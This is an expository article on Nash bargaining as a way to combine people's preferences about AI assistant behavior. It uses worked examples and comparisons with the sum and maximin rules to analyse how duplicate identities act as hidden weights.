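# Duplicate identities in Nash bargaining over AI behavior

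## Combining preferences about AI behavior by bargaining

Nash bargaining is a method for choosing one outcome when several parties want different things. It selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is how much better off it is with an agreement than without one. John Nash proposed the method in 1950 as an account of negotiation, and AI researchers have since adopted it as one way to combine people's preferences about how an AI system should behave. The product includes one gain for each name on the list of parties, so a person who enters under several names is counted several times.

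The need to combine preferences comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses those marks to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, and then trains the language model to score well. This procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single right answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when people disagree because they want different things, the fitted reward is in effect a collective decision, made by a rule that is implicit in the training objective. They report that in an idealized version of RLHF, this rule is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn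 alternative.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong when a developer pools everyone's comparisons. Half of a population ranks three answers from first to last, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Everyone values the middle answer half as much as their favorite and their last choice at nothing. The pooled comparisons rank the three answers equally, so the developer may end up picking, by chance, an answer that is worth nothing to half the people. If the developer kept the two halves' preferences separate and then combined them with an explicit rule such as the Nash product, it would pick the middle answer.

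### The model

An outcome divides probability among a short list of things an AI system could do in some kind of situation, say 90% to one behavior and 10% to another. The percentages can also stand for shares of cases. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017), a study of voting over such mixtures, treats a lottery, a split of time and a split of money as the same mathematical object. It is aimed at low-stakes decisions that recur often, and a language model that answers similar prompts all day fits that description better than a one-off election does.

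A participant is one real person whose preferences are to count. Each participant has a utility for each behavior, which is a number for how much they want it. Their utility for a mixture of behaviors is the average of those numbers, weighted by the behaviors' probabilities. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot agree between the park and the movies and toss a coin. Each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the park and the movies.

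The bargaining model also needs a disagreement point, the utilities everyone gets if the parties reach no agreement. In a real negotiation, any party can cause this outcome by refusing to agree. People who answer a survey about an AI system usually have no such veto, so the designer has to specify what happens if there is no agreement. The developer might withhold the system or keep the previous version running. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures what a model is worth to each person against a baseline of choosing at random between two options, which could also serve as the disagreement point.

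This choice matters more for a product than for a sum. Subtracting a constant from one person's utility lowers every possible sum by the same amount, so the best outcome stays the same, but it can change which outcome has the largest product. Zhong and colleagues, for example, add a fixed constant to every reward to keep all values positive, and they note that a different constant could lead to a different policy.

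### The Nash product and its axioms

Write uᵢ for the utility of party i under some outcome and dᵢ for its utility at the disagreement point. The Nash product is

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

and the Nash solution is the feasible outcome that makes this number as large as possible without leaving anyone below their disagreement utility. Nash did not simply posit the product. He wrote down four axioms and proved that, when the parties can agree on lotteries, no other rule satisfies all of them:

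- Efficiency: no other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's position, all parties get the same utility.
- Independence of the utility scale: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them (the disagreement utility included), leaves the chosen outcome unchanged.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes drop out and the chosen one remains available, it remains the choice.

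The last axiom is controversial, and objections to it led to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975, which gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, the other three axioms also allow products in which each gain has its own exponent, or weight, which he interprets as bargaining power. In the symmetric version, every weight is 1.

Much of the appeal for AI lies in the third axiom, because nobody knows how to put two people's utilities on a common scale and maximizing a product doesn't require it. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that a developer therefore need not tune the relative sizes of the rewards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists the product as independent of the scale, while Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*,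 fault work that maximizes Nash welfare for depending on it. The disagreement point explains the difference. Many machine-learning versions multiply raw utilities without subtracting the disagreement utilities, so adding a constant to one person's utilities changes the result, although multiplying them by a positive constant still does not.

The product also favors outcomes that are tolerable to everyone. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to all annotators with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but for two annotators, one from each half, the product is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. If anyone's gain is zero, the product is zero. For reasons like these, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building Nash welfare into reward modeling. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an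 assistant on the product of the user's welfare and the model's own.

The training method "Nash learning from human feedback" can be confused with Nash bargaining because of its name. It looks for the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game between policies and does not maximize a product of gains.

### The sum and maximin rules

The utilitarian sum rule selects the outcome with the largest total utility. Halpern and colleagues call it a standard goal in alignment. The moral argument for it is that an improvement counts the same whoever receives it. It is also practical because totals are easy to work with. *Algorithmic Impact* reduces the whole problem to maximizing a linear function over a convex set, for which economists have well-developed tools.

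The standing objection to adding up people's rewards is that the result depends on how each person's rewards are scaled. Alamdari and colleagues observe that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person's preferences stay the same. Someone who infers rewards from behavior cannot tell the doubled function from the original.

The maximin rule chooses the outcome that is best for whoever is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue for it because a single reward model can override a minority's preferences. In one experiment with movie reviews, a majority of the simulated feedback favored positive sentiment and a minority favored concise answers. A language model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it concise. They propose inferring a separate reward for each subpopulation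 and then training for the group that is doing worst.

The Nash product sits between these two, and a single formula makes this exact. For positive utilities v₁ to vₙ, Zhong and colleagues use the family

W(v) = ((v₁^α + … + vₙ^α) / n)^(1/α)

with α at most 1. At α = 1 it is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as α falls toward minus infinity only the smallest utility matters. Lowering α means caring more about the people at the bottom.

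### Ten people and two behaviors

Suppose ten people have to decide how an assistant handles questions about medication doses. Nine want it to answer directly (behavior A), and one wants it to refer the user to a pharmacist (behavior B). Each person has utility 1 for their favorite and 0 for the other, and the disagreement point is 0 for everyone. If the probability of B is p, each of the nine has utility 1 − p, and the tenth person has utility p.

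The Nash product is (1 − p)⁹ × p. Its logarithm is 9 log(1 − p) + log p, which peaks where 9/(1 − p) = 1/p, at p = 0.1. The sum is 9(1 − p) + p = 9 − 8p, which is largest at p = 0. The smaller of 1 − p and p is largest when they are equal, at p = 0.5.

| Rule | Probability of B | Utility of each of the nine | Utility of the tenth person | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
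| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Maximin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Under the sum rule, the tenth person gains nothing by taking part. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) describe the same effect in *Funding Public Projects*, using an Italian program that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organization. If taxpayers listed every organization they approved of and the government maximized total satisfaction, all the money would normally go to the most popular one, and people who did not care for it would have little reason to take part.

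Maximin may err in the other direction. One person gets half of the decision whether nine or ninety-nine people are on the other side. Aziz and colleagues say that group size does not matter under this rule, which treats a unanimous group as one person. They find that acceptable when a club has to provide essential training to each member, but hard to defend when citizens divide a budget.

Maximizing the product gives one person in ten a tenth of the decision. More generally, if m people out of n want B and the rest want A, the product is largest at p = m/n. This formula no longer applies with more behaviors and overlapping tastes, but if everyone simply likes or dislikes each behavior, any group with identical preferences still gets a behavior it likes with a probability at least equal to its share of the list. Brandl and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Bogomolnaia and co-authors that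 makes this guarantee a strong argument for the product. Among all rules that apply some fixed function to each person's utility and maximize the total, only the product gives the guarantee. The sum rule is one of these rules, and so is the product, since maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms.

The example also lets us check the claims about scale. Suppose the tenth person's utilities are multiplied by ten, so that B is worth 10 to them. The sum becomes 9 + p, which is largest at p = 1, so B is chosen with certainty. Maximin equates 1 − p with 10p, which lowers the probability of B to about 0.09, so the person who seems to care more gets less. The Nash product is ten times larger at every p, so its peak stays at 0.1.

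Moving the disagreement point has a larger effect. If the fallback were a coin toss between A and B, everyone would start from an expected utility of 0.5. Raising the probability of A would put the tenth person below that, and lowering it would put the other nine below it. The coin toss would then be the only outcome that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement, so the tenth person would keep a 50% chance of getting B.

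### Participants and identities

So far each of the ten people has appeared once. In practice, a developer receives a list of entries, such as accounts on a survey site or annotator numbers in a dataset. An identity is one name under which somebody submits a set of preferences, and one participant may control several. A copy is an extra identity with exactly the same preferences as the participant behind it. For example, if the tenth person opens a second account and gives the same answers as before, that account is a copy.

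All three rules take identities as their only input. The sum adds one utility per identity, maximin depends on the lowest utility of any identity, and the product multiplies one gain per identity, so a participant with k identical entries contributes k equal factors. If eleven entries arrive, nine for A and two for B, the two for B may come from two people or from one person entered twice. The input is the same in both cases, so each rule returns the same outcome. Nash's symmetry axiom does not prevent this, because it requires equal treatment of entries, which guarantees equal treatment of people only if each person has exactly one entry.

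Zhong and colleagues explicitly assume that the developer knows which party each comparison comes from, that parties persist across prompts, and that nobody answers strategically. A party in their model can be an individual or a stakeholder group with many annotators answering on its behalf, and they take the list of parties as given. Chakraborty and colleagues' method instead uses subpopulations, which an algorithm infers from the feedback.

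## How k copies become a weight of k

Suppose participant 1 enters under k identities, an original and k − 1 copies, while the other n − 1 participants enter once each. The list then has n + k − 1 entries. If the copies also share their owner's disagreement utility, the k equal factors in the Nash product multiply to a single factor with exponent k:

(u₁ − d₁)^k × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

A developer who openly gave participant 1 weight k and everyone else weight 1 would use this same expression. Since the two products are equal for every outcome, the same outcome maximizes both. The symmetric Nash solution over n + k − 1 identities is therefore the asymmetric Nash solution over n participants with weights (k, 1, …, 1). If several people make copies, each person's weight is the number of identities they control.

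Only the ratios between weights matter, because raising the whole product to a positive power does not change which outcome maximizes it. If everyone opens a second account, all the weights double and the outcome stays the same. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The copier's weight is then k/(k + n − 1), their fraction of the list.

The equivalence assumes that adding copies does not change the disagreement point. This is true if the fallback does not depend on who is on the list, but not if the fallback is to pick an entry at random and do whatever that party prefers, since copies would then improve the copier's fallback as well.

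### The first-order condition

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, k log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ). A small change in the outcome, which changes each person's utility by some amount Δuᵢ, changes this sum by approximately

k × Δu₁/(u₁ − d₁) + Δu₂/(u₂ − d₂) + … + Δuₙ/(uₙ − dₙ)

Each fraction is a person's change in utility as a share of their current gain. At the Nash solution, no feasible small change makes the sum of these fractions positive. Suppose a change would raise one person's gain by 5% and lower another's by 4%. The change is an improvement if each has one identity, but if the person who loses has a copy, their 4% counts as 8% and the change is no longer an improvement.

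Now give k identities to the tenth person in the medication example, the one who wants a referral to a pharmacist (B) rather than a direct answer (A). With p again the probability of B, the logarithm of the product becomes 9 log(1 − p) + k log p. It peaks where k/p = 9/(1 − p), so

p = k/(k + 9)

| Identities of the tenth person | Entries on the list | Probability of B | Utility of each of the nine |
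|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 91 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

If only the copier, out of n people, wants B, the probability of B is k/(k + n − 1). To raise that probability to one half, the copier needs n − 1 identities, as many as there are people on the other side.

Each extra identity adds 1 to the tenth person's weight, but how much this changes the outcome depends on the available behaviors. Suppose the assistant could also answer directly and suggest that a pharmacist confirm the dose (behavior C), and all ten people value this at 0.7. With one identity each, the product is largest when C has probability 1/3 and A has probability 2/3, which gives the tenth person a utility of 0.23. A second identity raises that to 0.42 and a third to 0.58. With four identities, the assistant always does C and the tenth person gets 0.7. More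 copies then change nothing until the tenth person has 22 identities, when B gets a small probability.

A participant's weight does, however, guarantee them a minimum gain. Let w be participant 1's weight when all the weights add up to 1, let x be their gain at the Nash solution, and let b be the largest gain they could have without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. Suppose we move a small fraction t of the way from the Nash solution toward the outcome that gives them b. Their gain grows by a fraction t(b/x − 1), and everyone else's shrinks by at most a fraction t. The Nash solution already maximizes the weighted product of gains, so to first order this step cannot increase it. Therefore w(b/x − 1) − (1 − w) is at most zero, which rearranges to x ≥ wb. For example, a person who holds a tenth of the list gets at least a tenth of their best possible gain.

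For two people, Anbarci and Sun (2012) show in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* that this floor and independence of irrelevant alternatives together determine the rule. The floor is what each person would expect from a lottery that makes one of them dictator, with chances α and 1 − α. The only rule that meets both conditions is the Nash solution with weights α and 1 − α. Someone with two identities against one therefore gets at least what they would expect if the person whose name was drawn at random from the list of three chose the outcome.

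### Kalai's theorem

Economists had studied the weighted product for its own sake. Anbarci and Sun credit the first asymmetric version to Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, who extended Nash's theory to parties that lack information about each other and derived a generalized Nash product from a set of axioms. A much simpler derivation followed five years later, and it also connected weights with copies. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved two things about two people with a fixed disagreement point:

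- The rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are exactly the ones that maximize a weighted product.
- These nonsymmetric rules are exactly the ones that result from applying the symmetric Nash solution to replicated problems, in which each person appears some number of times.

Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, give a precise form of the first statement. In place of efficiency, they require both people to end up strictly above their disagreement utilities, which rules out a weight of zero. The rule then depends on one number, α, which is the first person's share when two people divide one unit of utility and both get nothing if they disagree. The second person gets 1 − α. Symmetry would force α to be one half. Without symmetry, α can be anything between 0 and 1, and its value and the other axioms together determine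 the solution to every other problem.

In any problem that allows lotteries, some outcome maximizes the product with weights α and 1 − α. We can rescale both people's utilities so that disagreement is worth 0 to each of them and this outcome is worth α to the first and 1 − α to the second. By the scale axiom, rescaling does not change which outcome the rule picks. Each person's weight now equals their gain, so the weights and gains cancel in the first-order condition, leaving Δu₁ + Δu₂ ≤ 0 for every feasible step. No feasible outcome can then have a total utility above 1, because a lottery that gave such an outcome a small probability would be a feasible step that raised the total. The rescaled problem is therefore the one-unit problem with some outcomes missing. The rule's choice in the one-unit problem is still available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must choose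 it here too.

The second statement follows from the algebra at the start of this section. If the first person has k identities and the second has m, then α = k/(k + m). Three identities against two give a weight of 0.6, and seven against thirteen give 0.35. Whole numbers of identities can produce only fractions, so no list gives a weight of exactly 1/√2, which is about 0.7071. But 7 identities out of 10, 71 out of 100, and 707 out of 1,000 give weights that get steadily closer to it. When lotteries are possible, the peak of the weighted product moves continuously with the weights, so the outcomes converge as well. For this reason *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition*, a 1989 book chapter, describes Kalai's result as covering replications "or limits of such replications".

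Kalai's theorem shows which of Nash's axioms an objection to copies can rest on. A rule skewed by copies is still efficient and still independent of the scale of utilities and of irrelevant alternatives. It violates only Nash's requirement that the rule treat people equally.

Replication has an innocent use, for instance when one negotiator represents a larger group than another, and the abstract of Kalai's paper does not mention cheating. But a published review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) presents it as a way to cheat, listing as a drawback of the Nash solution that a player can often get more by fictitiously dividing their interests between two formally independent agents. The review also distinguishes Kalai's version of replication from one in which the agents split a single payoff. Kalai's version fits a choice of AI behavior, because a person with several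 names values the assistant's behavior as much under each name as they would under one.

The first half of the theorem needs lotteries, or at least something close to them. Qin and colleagues give an example in which two people can reach the utility pairs (1, 0), (0.3, 0.2) and (0, 1), along with anything on the straight lines from the middle pair to the other two, but cannot mix the two extremes directly. When the first person has about 0.56 of the total weight, two very different outcomes tie for the largest product. A copy that moves the weight past that point can change the outcome sharply. With one identity each, the product is largest when the first person gets 0.19 and the second gets 0.5. If the first person adds one copy, it is largest when they get 0.67 and the second gets 0.10. The copy still acts as a weight of 2, which follows from algebra alone, but the outcome no longer changes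 smoothly with the weight. A developer who has to choose among a few fixed policies, without mixing them, may face the same problem.

### Weights as chances to make a proposal

The same weights can also be derived by modeling the negotiation itself. *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution* (Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski, 2010) models any number of parties who need unanimous agreement. In each round one party proposes an outcome, and the parties accept or reject it in turn. After a rejection, the talks may break down for good, which leaves everyone at the disagreement point. Otherwise a new round begins, possibly with a different proposer.

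Britz and colleagues study equilibria in which no party's strategy depends on the earlier history of the talks. As the risk of breakdown shrinks toward zero, all parties' proposals converge to the weighted Nash solution. Each party's weight is its long-run share of the proposals. If a new random draw picks the proposer each time, this share is the party's chance of being drawn.

For two sides, a little algebra shows why. Let q be the chance that the person who wants B makes the next proposal, let δ be the chance that talks continue after a rejection, and let V be the utility this person expects before anyone knows who will propose. The other side then expects 1 − V. Whoever proposes offers the other side just enough to make it accept, which is δ times what it expects from another round, and keeps the rest. The person who wants B therefore gets 1 − δ(1 − V) when proposing and δV when responding:

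V = q × [1 − δ(1 − V)] + (1 − q) × δV

This simplifies to V = q. The nine people who want A accept and reject the same proposals, so the calculation also covers the ten-person example. If every name on the list is equally likely to be drawn, the tenth person proposes with probability k/(k + 9), which is the probability of B that maximizes the Nash product.

With two identities, for instance, the tenth person's chance of proposing is 0.18. If talks have a 90% chance of continuing after each rejection, this person proposes a probability of 0.26 for B, and the others propose 0.16. At 99%, the proposals are 0.19 and 0.18.

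In this model, extra names give a person more turns at proposing, and a person who expects more turns can hold out for more when responding to someone else's proposal. The extra names add no power to block, because agreement has to be unanimous and a person with one name can already veto every proposal.

This account has limits. The theorem for many parties assumes that their utilities can vary independently, but two names with identical preferences always get the same utility. We can therefore apply it only if we treat each person as one party whose chance of proposing is the sum of their names' chances. Britz and colleagues also point to work on negotiations over a single number, such as a tax rate, in which the agreement has no general relationship to the weighted Nash solution.

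Weights don't always come from proposals. Anbarci and Sun describe a 1986 result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky in which two parties alternate offers and the weights depend on how patient each one is. Opening a second account doesn't make anyone more patient, so in that setting there would be no reason for a copy to add weight. This affects how to interpret the exponent k, but it doesn't protect a developer who maximizes the product over a list of names from duplicates, because no negotiation takes place and the exponent comes from the multiplication.

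Vidal Puga (2007), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, finds a similar pattern for groups. When all players have the same chance to make proposals and keep it after joining a coalition, the outcome is a weighted version of the Shapley value (a standard way to divide what players can earn together), with each coalition weighted by its size. A coalition would lose that advantage if its members had to share one chance to propose, whereas a copier turns one player's chance into several.

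### Why the change of weights is hard to see

A developer who gives someone a weight of 2 has to write that number somewhere, and a reviewer can ask who chose it and why. When the extra weight comes from copies, no such number is recorded. The formula still has an exponent of 1 on every gain, and the code treats every entry alike, so a reviewer can see the unequal weights only by grouping the entries by the person behind them.

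Testing the symmetry axiom on entries would not reveal the problem either. Suppose the tenth person has two identities, so that the list contains nine entries for A and two for B. Swapping the preferences of any two entries leaves nine for A and two for B, so the probability of B stays at 0.18. If the tester instead swaps the preferences of two people, so that the person with two identities wants A and one of the others wants B, there are still nine people for A and one for B. But the list now has ten entries for A and one for B, and the probability of B falls to 0.09. This second test exposes the inequality, but to run it the tester must know which entries belong to the same person.

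Checks for exaggeration fail for a different reason: a copier has not exaggerated anything. A lie about preferences can lead to the same outcome. Suppose the tenth person enters only once but falsely claims that a direct answer is worse than no agreement, giving it a utility of −1 while B stays at 1. Their stated gain is then 2p − 1, and the product (1 − p)⁹ × (2p − 1) peaks at p = 0.55. Entering eleven times with honest preferences also gives p = 11/(11 + 9) = 0.55.

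The developer can undo the lie by rescaling the utilities in every entry so that the least favorite behavior is worth the same as disagreement and the favorite is worth 1. The probability of B then returns to 0.1. Rescaling does not change the eleven identities' utilities, which are already 0 and 1 and are all true. Asking the tenth person to justify their preference would not help either, because they really do want the assistant to refer people to a pharmacist, and the false information is in the list of names.

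The scale axiom also makes it harder to spot copies by comparing raw scores. If a second account triples the first one's utility for every behavior, with disagreement still at zero, its scores look different but it adds a full unit of weight. A search for duplicates would have to put all entries on a common scale before comparing them.

The outcome carries some information about the weights. In the two-behavior example, p = k/(k + 9), so k = 9p/(1 − p). If the probability of B is 0.5, someone who knows that nine real people want A and one wants B can infer that the tenth person had a weight of 9. Someone without an independent count of the people can't distinguish this case from eighteen people split evenly.

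## How much copies gain under the product, the sum and maximin

Copies give a participant more weight under the sum rule, as they do under the Nash product. If participant 1 has k identities, the sum rule maximizes k × u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. Copies have no effect under maximin, because repeating a participant's utility does not change the smallest utility.

Under the other two rules, the benefit of the extra weight depends on the problem. One measure of this benefit is the gain factor, a participant's utility gain with copies divided by their gain without them. A gain factor of 1 means that copying did not change the participant's gain.

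Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, give a formula that explains much of the difference between the rules. They ask whose preference labels a developer should collect when it can afford only a few. They score each option with the family of rules that Zhong and colleagues use, but they add weights and write ρ for α, so the family still runs from the sum (ρ = 1) through the product (ρ = 0) toward maximin. In this family, a small improvement in someone's utility counts in proportion to

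weight × utility^(ρ − 1)

Under the sum the exponent is 0, so an improvement for the copier counts k times as much as the same improvement for anyone else, however well off the copier already is. Under the product the exponent is −1, so the copier's influence on the outcome weakens as their utility rises.

### Nine people against one

If the tenth person in the medication example has k identities, the product gives B, the referral to a pharmacist, a probability of p = k/(k + 9). The sum over all identities is

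9(1 − p) + kp = 9 + (k − 9)p

This total is linear in p. When k is below 9, it falls as p increases, so the best p is 0. When k is above 9, it rises, so the best p is 1. At k = 9, every mixture has the same total. Maximin still sets p equal to 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2.

| Identities of the tenth person | Probability of B: product | Probability of B: sum | Probability of B: maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
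| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 | tie | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |

Under the product, the gain factor with k identities is 10k/(k + 9), which is 1.8 for two identities and 5 for nine. The first copy raises the probability of B by 0.08 and the ninth raises it by less than 0.03. Under the sum, the first seven copies have no effect, the eighth produces a tie and the ninth makes B certain. The gain factor under the sum is undefined because the tenth person started with a gain of zero.

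Manipulating the sum also requires more knowledge than manipulating the product. Under the sum, the tenth person has to know roughly how many people are on the other side, because stopping at eight identities gains them nothing. Under the product, they gain from opening even one extra account, without knowing anything about the others.

However, a successful attack does more damage under the sum than under the product. The total utility of the ten real people is 9 − 8p. When the tenth person has ten identities, this total falls from 9 to 1 under the sum and from 8.2 to 4.8 under the product.

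Copies have no effect under maximin, a property Aziz and colleagues call clone invariance. But maximin gives the lone dissenter half of the decision from the start. Under the product, the dissenter needs eight copies, or nine identities in total, to get that much. The nine people who want A therefore do just as badly under maximin with no copies as under the product after that attack.

The product provably has the opposite property when people either like or dislike each behavior. Anyone who votes is strictly better off than if they had abstained, unless they would have had full utility anyway. So a person who doesn't already have full utility gains when someone with identical preferences joins, and the rule treats a copy as another such person.

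A result by Brandl and colleagues implies a minimum size for this effect. They study donors who pool their money, and they weight each donor by the amount contributed. If all contributions are equal and people only like or dislike each project, their main inequality implies that adding one entry to a list of T entries moves the entrant's utility at least 1/(T + 1) of the way from its previous level to 1. The original and its copy have the same utility, so the copier gains at least this much. In the medication example, the list grows from 10 to 11, and the tenth person's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9/11 ≈ 0.18, which is exactly the minimum. With any other pattern of likes and dislikes in which the copier starts at 0.1 on a list of ten, the first copy would gain the copier at least as much.

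### Ten people with ten favorites

Now suppose each of the ten people has a different favorite behavior, worth 1 to them, and values the other nine at zero. The first person has k identities. Under the product, each behavior's probability is proportional to the number of identities that favor it, so the first person's favorite gets k/(k + 9) and every other favorite gets 1/(k + 9).

If the copier has k identities and p₁ is the probability of the copier's favorite, the sum over identities is kp₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1 + (k − 1)p₁. With k = 1, every mixture ties, and Aziz and colleagues' version of the sum rule averages over the tied behaviors, which gives each person 0.1. With k = 2, the total is 1 + p₁, so the sum rule gives all of the probability to the copier's favorite. Maximin gives each of the ten behaviors a probability of 0.1, because their probabilities add up to 1 and the smallest therefore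 cannot exceed 0.1.

| Identities of the copier | Copier's utility: product | Copier's utility: sum | Copier's utility: maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 (tie) | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |

A single copy now has a gain factor of 10 under the sum and 1.8 under the product. In the medication example, a single copy gained nothing under the sum.

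The numbers for the product are the same in both examples, and Aziz and colleagues explain why. They imagine a polarized society in which people and outcomes have colors and everyone likes only outcomes of their own color. Under the product, a red person's utility depends on how many green people there are but not on which green outcomes those people prefer. The sum and maximin lack this property. Aziz and colleagues show this by comparing two cases with three people. In the first case, everyone has a different favorite, and both rules give each favorite a third of the probability. In the second, two of the three share a favorite, which gets all the probability under the sum and half under maximin. The product gives those two people's favorites a total of two thirds in both cases.

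For a copier who faces nine other people, this means that the honest blocs (groups of people with the same favorite) matter a great deal under two of the rules and not at all under the third:

| How the other nine people divide | Product: copier's utility with 2 identities | Sum: identities needed to take everything | Maximin: copier's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bloc of nine | 0.18 | 10 | 0.50 |
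| Three blocs of three | 0.18 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Nine separate people | 0.18 | 2 | 0.10 |

Under the sum, a copier needs one more identity than the largest rival bloc has to win. A large survey therefore offers little protection by itself if opinion is fragmented. If a thousand people each have a different favorite, the copier needs only two identities, the same number as with ten such people. Under the product, a single copy among a thousand people raises the copier's share only from 1/1,000 to 2/1,001.

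### Two people on a curved frontier

In both examples, one side can gain probability only if another side loses the same amount. Often, though, intermediate behaviors suit everyone fairly well. For example, an assistant can be more or less cautious, and two people with opposite favorites may both find a moderate setting almost as good as their favorite. The frontier, the set of efficient utility pairs, then bulges outward.

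In this example, two people's utilities have the quarter circle u₁² + u₂² = 1 as their frontier, with both utilities at least zero. Either person can get 1 if the other gets 0. At the midpoint each gets about 0.707, while a coin toss between the two extremes would give each 0.5 on average. The first person has k identities.

Let s = u₁², so u₂² = 1 − s. The logarithm of the product is (k/2) log s + (1/2) log(1 − s), which peaks at s = k/(k + 1). The copier gets √(k/(k + 1)) under the product.

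The sum rule maximizes ku₁ + u₂. A small increase in u₁ lowers u₂ by u₁/u₂ times as much, so the sum is largest when u₁/u₂ = k. Since u₁² + u₂² = 1, the copier's utility is then k/√(k² + 1). Maximin sets the two utilities equal for every k.

| Identities of the copier | Copier (other person): product | Copier (other person): sum | Copier (other person): maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 (0.707) | 0.707 (0.707) | 0.707 (0.707) |
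| 2 | 0.816 (0.577) | 0.894 (0.447) | 0.707 (0.707) |
| 4 | 0.894 (0.447) | 0.970 (0.243) | 0.707 (0.707) |
| 9 | 0.949 (0.316) | 0.994 (0.110) | 0.707 (0.707) |

All three rules agree when nobody copies, so this example isolates the effect of the copies. A copier gains more under the sum than under the product at every k above 1. The ratio of the two people's utilities is √k under the product and k under the sum, so a copier needs k² identities under the product to do as well as with k under the sum, for example 81 instead of nine.

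The sum no longer has a threshold. As the outcome moves along the curve toward the copier's favorite, each further gain for the copier means a larger loss for the other person, and the sum is largest where that loss is k times the gain. With two identities, the gain factors are modest, at 1.15 for the product and 1.26 for the sum, because the copier started at 0.707 and cannot go above 1.

### Frontier shape, blocs and close votes

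The formula from Ding and colleagues shows how the shape of the frontier matters. In the medication example, the pulls of the two sides balance where k × p^(ρ − 1) = 9 × (1 − p)^(ρ − 1), which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = (k/9)^(1/(1 − ρ))

The same calculation on the quarter circle gives u₁/u₂ = k^(1/(2 − ρ)). This exponent never exceeds 1, so no rule in the family produces a jump there. On the straight frontier, the exponent grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, and the smooth response turns into a jump. At ρ = 0.9, for instance, the tenth person gets 0.24 with eight identities and 0.74 with ten.

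Lowering ρ reduces the effect of copies in both cases. One of Ding and colleagues' main experimental settings combines ρ = −5 with double weight for a designated tenth of the people. In the medication example, doubling the tenth person's weight would double the ratio of p to 1 − p under the product but raise it by only 12% at ρ = −5. Ding and colleagues, whose developer chooses among a finite number of allocations, also prove that if exactly one allocation of labels is best for the worst-off person, the developer chooses it at every sufficiently low ρ, whatever the weights are. When the developer can mix behaviors in any proportion, as in the medication example, the effect of a copy shrinks toward zero as ρ falls but does not reach it.

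If the frontier has a sharp corner, a party's first few copies can gain it nothing, even under the product and the sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the weighted Nash solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, and the person's degrees of belief are the weights. In one of their examples with two parties, each party's favorite option is worth 1 to that party and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. The product selects the compromise with certainty whenever the first party's share of the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

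Now suppose there are only two people, one of whom has k identities. With two identities, this person has two thirds of the weight, and the product still picks the compromise. Once the copier's share of the weight, w, is above 0.7, the product mixes the compromise with the copier's favorite. If the favorite has probability t, the copier's utility is 0.7 + 0.3t and the other person's is 0.7(1 − t). The product peaks at t = (w − 0.7)/0.3, which gives the copier a utility of exactly w. The sum over identities is 0.7(k + 1) for the compromise and k for the copier's favorite, so the favorite wins under the sum once k is above 2.33.

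| Identities of the copier | Copier's utility: product | Copier's utility: sum | Copier's utility: maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.70 |

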